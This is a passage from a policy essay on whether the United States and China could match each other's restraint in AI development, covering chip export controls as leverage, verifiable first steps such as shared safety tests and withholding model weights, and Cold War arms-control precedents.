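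The United States has never offered China looser chip controls in exchange for restraint on AI. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia and other companies sell China high-end chips in return for a quarter of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The decision did not depend on China's conduct on AI safety. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by restricting China's use of chips in other countries. Chinese leaders would find it hard to see any connection between their restraint and their supply of chips.

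The controls' history also makes them look like bad faith. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the idea that governments could control AI by restricting computing hardware, with China gradually becoming the main target. A mutual pause would rely on the same idea, so when an American official proposes counting chips and limiting new data centres for the sake of safety, a Chinese official will remember the earlier controls. In April, before the slowdown debate began, Guo rejected American accusations that China was taking AI laboratories' intellectual property and urged the United States to end its "technological coercion" (*Xinhua's China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026).

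The controls also lose value as leverage over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. FDD reports that after Trump's December 2025 offer, Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some of the approved chips. A threat to withhold a product is weaker if the buyer's own government is discouraging the purchase. But Chinese developers still went to great lengths to rent and smuggle American chips in 2026, so the leverage had not disappeared.

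Offering China chips as part of a deal would be awkward, because every chip sold would make a later breakout faster. The United States could reduce that risk by allowing sales only to data centres that inspectors could visit, and by releasing the chips in stages as long as China kept to the agreement. China would get something for accepting second place, and the deal would finally make the link between restraint and chips explicit. If the United States offered nothing like this, Beijing would have good reason to see the export controls simply as a way to stay ahead.

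### What would count as matching

To match American restraint, China would have to respond to an American step by forgoing something its developers would otherwise have done. A dialogue or a declaration would not be enough. China's existing safety reviews would not qualify, because it introduced them for its own reasons. A few months without a new Chinese model would not qualify either, because companies could simply be short of chips.

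Even a real response might be hard to recognise unless the two governments had discussed it beforehand. The United States could announce, for example, that its companies would not release models above a certain level of hacking ability until outside testers had approved them, and invite China to apply the same rule within three months. If a Chinese company then held back a model that failed the test, that would be reciprocity on a small scale. Some possible first steps are easier to observe than others:

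| Step | What the other side could observe | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named officials to manage AI risks | Whether they meet and answer each other | Costs nothing |
| Reports through the incident channel | How soon they arrive, and whether they fit other evidence | Embarrassing incidents may go unreported |
| The same safety tests in both countries | Results that the other side can repeat | Companies may keep stronger models to themselves |
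| Withholding the weights of models that fail | Whether the company publishes them | It can still use and improve the models |
| Outside evaluators in one leading company on each side | How much access they get | Shows nothing about other laboratories |
| Postponing a very large data centre | Satellite images of the site | Lack of money or chips could explain the delay |

The first of these is Beall's proposal that the two presidents acknowledge the shared risk in one sentence and each appoint an official with the power to work out the details.

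Withholding model weights would be the strongest early sign that China was matching American restraint, because releasing them is central to how its companies compete. It would also be unusually easy to verify, since a company cannot publish a model secretly. American companies mostly keep their weights private already, so the United States would have to offer something else, such as letting Chinese testers examine its closed models, as American testers can already do with the Chinese models they can download.

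None of these steps would slow China's progress by much, and a country willing to take them might still refuse a pause. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes this point about the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it did not limit China's AI development, and Beijing is far less likely to accept such a limit. CFR adds that American–Soviet negotiations achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. The test moratorium of 1958 is an exception, but the superpowers' first written agreements of this kind came within a year of the crisis. A serious AI accident in China might change Beijing's position faster than any American offer, and an incident channel already in use would give the two governments a starting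 point for negotiations.
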